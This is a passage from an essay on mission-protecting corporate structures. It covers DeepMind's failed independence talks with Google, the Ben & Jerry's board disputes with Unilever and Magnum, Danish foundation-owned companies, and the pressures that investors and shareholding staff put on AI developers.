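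DeepMind proposed several arrangements to Google, including a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, according to Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*. The Verge Today, citing a Wall Street Journal article by Parmy Olson, reported that DeepMind thought a single company should not control AI as powerful as the kind it was trying to build. Google ended the talks in April 2021. It told DeepMind that such a structure made no sense after all the money Google had put in, according to a passage quoted in *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*.

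The founders had no legal power to overturn this refusal. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, the year Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it, so the laboratory could not have supported itself for long. Google's position was also reasonable from its shareholders' point of view, since they had paid for research that an independent DeepMind could have withheld from them.

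After the talks ended, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI team, Google Brain, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. In February 2025 Google revised its published principles, dropping a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The founders had the most bargaining power before they sold the company, when they could have refused to sell without a contract that outsiders could enforce.

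### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

Ben & Jerry's got that kind of contract when the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000. The merger agreement preserved a separate board with its own powers. Cohen (2022), in *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*, put the agreement on the public record. The board was to have 11 members: the chief executive, seven independent directors, two directors chosen by the company Meadowbrook Lane, and one chosen by Unilever.

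| Subject | The board's power | Unilever's power |
|---|---|---|
| Social mission | Has primary responsibility | Must not stop Ben & Jerry's from meeting its obligations |
| Brand | Can block new products, marketing or licenses that a majority reasonably finds inconsistent with the brand | Has primary responsibility for finance and operations |
| Business plan | Takes part in good-faith consultation | Makes the final decision |
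| Chief executive | Advises through a committee | Appoints, pays and removes |
| Independent directors | Choose their own successors | Can remove one only if a majority of them asks |
| Charity | Decides who receives the money | Can end the funding after ten years if the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's work is no longer "reasonably acceptable" |

These terms were more definite than any AI developer's pledge. The charity payment, for instance, began at $1.1 million a year and rose with producer prices and sales volume, so if both doubled, Ben & Jerry's would owe $4.4 million. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief filed jointly with the independent directors, quotes a Unilever lawyer on the board's permanence: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." It also credits the board with preventing the closure of a Vermont factory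 and resisting cheaper ingredients, and puts the foundation's income from Unilever at more than $68 million over 24 years.

The arrangement held for about two decades. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded by selling the brand's rights in Israel to a local businessman, Avi Zinger, who would continue the sales, and Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever, as Fortune (2022) reported. A judge refused to block the deal. In a settlement in December 2022, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to make a series of payments, including $2 million a year for at least ten years to Canaan Fair Trade, which buys almonds from Palestinian farmers.

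The independent directors sued again in November 2024. They alleged that Unilever had blocked statements calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and criticizing President Trump, and had pushed out a chief executive who cooperated with them. Unilever denied censoring the brand and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily, according to Stempel (2026), in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*.

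In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within days, Magnum introduced a new code of conduct and a nine-year term limit, counting past service, for Ben & Jerry's directors. Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that the term limit removed three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January six of the eight directors had gone. The remaining two were a Unilever appointee and the chief executive, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026).

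The merger agreement says Unilever may not remove an independent director unless most of the others ask it to. Magnum says it removed nobody, because it lawfully changed the bylaws and the directors no longer qualified. The directors say this amounted to removing them. If Magnum is right, an owner can get around a ban on removing directors by changing who is eligible.

### Who could sue for the social mission

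On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of another, mostly because he held that the independent directors' powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). The directors had argued that this reading would make the contract an illusory promise, because only the parent company, or a chief executive it had appointed, could sue the parent for breaking it. Castel thought the plain meaning of the agreement was against them.

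The negotiators in 2000 had considered enforcement. Food Online (2000) reported that two board members could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. These were probably the two whom Meadowbrook Lane chose. The independent directors, who brought the case in 2024, had primary responsibility for the mission but no right to go to court for it.

The surviving claims are narrower. Former directors can challenge the new eligibility rules, and the directors can sue on their own behalf over missed payments under the 2022 settlement, including money for the Palestinian almond farmers. Magnum and Unilever agreed to let the payment claims go ahead for now, so the judge has not ruled on their merits. But those claims rest on an amount, a schedule and a named recipient. The almond farmers are the people in these cases most like the maize farmer, and their best protection is a specific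 promise in a settlement rather than the company's social mission, though they depend on someone else to enforce it.

In a September counterclaim, Magnum accused Mittal of abusive behavior, of appointing friends to the board and of channeling about $350,000 from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation to a nonprofit she had founded, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Her lawyer called the allegations character assassination, and no court has ruled on them. A board that chooses its own successors does need some outside check, but an owner with that power can also use it to remove critics.

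In July 2026 the foundation said it would close at the end of the year after the parent company cut off its funding and evicted its three staff, Alfred (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down*. Alfred wrote that an audit had found conflicts of interest and weak financial controls, but the foundation says in its brief that the audit found no wrongdoing.

In August, Ben & Jerry's appointed three new independent directors: Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte. They have experience in civil rights, economic equity and free speech, according to *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026). Co-founder Ben Cohen said in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) that the company had added them improperly. A company spokesperson replied that the appointments complied with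 the merger agreement. The board still exists, but the previous independent directors did not choose its new members.

### Companies that foundations own

Mission-driven owners have kept control much longer in Denmark, where foundations control several of the largest companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, through an investment company it owns, holds about 28% of the shares of the drug maker Novo Nordisk but about 77% of the votes, so no takeover can succeed without its consent. Danish authorities supervise such foundations, must approve changes to their charters and can dismiss directors who neglect their duties.

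*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that foundation-owned companies listed on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than the other listed companies. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often than other companies. German studies have had more mixed results on profits.

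Foundation ownership may not have caused the longer survival. Founders tend to leave foundations companies that have already succeeded, so foundations start with better companies than average. The studies are still good evidence that a company can compete for decades without owners who want the profits for themselves.

Hansmann and Thomsen's *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021) found that Danish foundation-owned companies performed better when the foundation kept more distance from them, for example by having fewer people serve on both boards. OpenAI has chosen the opposite arrangement, with nearly the same people on both boards.

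Researchers have paid less attention to how foundations give. The Novo Nordisk Foundation awarded grants of about 10 billion kroner ($1.5 billion) in 2024, roughly 1% of its investment company's assets. Much of its money has gone to research in Denmark and nearby countries, though it also funds health work in poorer ones. Secure control of a company can preserve a foundation's wealth for a century, but it doesn't make the foundation give quickly or far from home.

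In October 2025, the foundation showed how strong its control was. Novo Nordisk was losing ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, and the foundation wanted to overhaul the board faster than the directors did. The chair and six other directors agreed to leave, and the following month shareholders elected the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, as the new chair, without a staff revolt. But the dispute was about how to make the business more successful, so it did not test whether the foundation would give up profit for its charitable purpose.

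### Outside capital and staff who own shares

These few cases cannot show how often protective structures fail. OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's are well known because their disputes became public, while a board that quietly persuades managers to change course leaves little for outsiders to study. The companies also differ widely, including in what they sell and which country's law applies. The cases do show that protective structures can fail or succeed, and they suggest why. Two of the likely reasons apply especially strongly to AI.

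Danish foundation-owned companies have mostly grown out of their own profits, but even they have had to adjust when they needed more money. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter used to require it to own more than half of the brewer's shares. In 2007 it changed the charter so that the company could sell new shares to pay for acquisitions, while the foundation kept a majority of the votes. AI developers depend far more on outside capital. A developer that has to return to investors every year or two must defend its structure each time. Investors can weaken that structure without breaking any rule, by making their money conditional on a change, as some of OpenAI's did before the 2025 restructuring.

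The other difference is the staff. When Jerry Greenfield, the brand's other co-founder, resigned in protest after 47 years, Magnum could still make the ice cream. OpenAI in 2023 could not have made new models without its researchers. Rivals wanted their skills, California law generally let them join a competitor at once, and Microsoft had the computers ready. Their stakes in OpenAI gave them a reason to resist anything that lowered its value. An employee with $3 million of stock loses $1.5 million if a board's decision halves the share price, whereas a nonprofit director with no shares loses no money.

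Employees sometimes use that power for a mission instead. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on software for analyzing military drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Employees' power may shrink as AI does more of their work. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and a walkout would do less harm to a laboratory that needs fewer researchers.

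Anthropic's investors could not vote out its leadership, because the founders hold a majority of the general vote. But a founder who wanted to give up much of the company's revenue for the public's benefit would still need lenders, suppliers and employees to cooperate. Many employees now own shares whose price they can see change every day.
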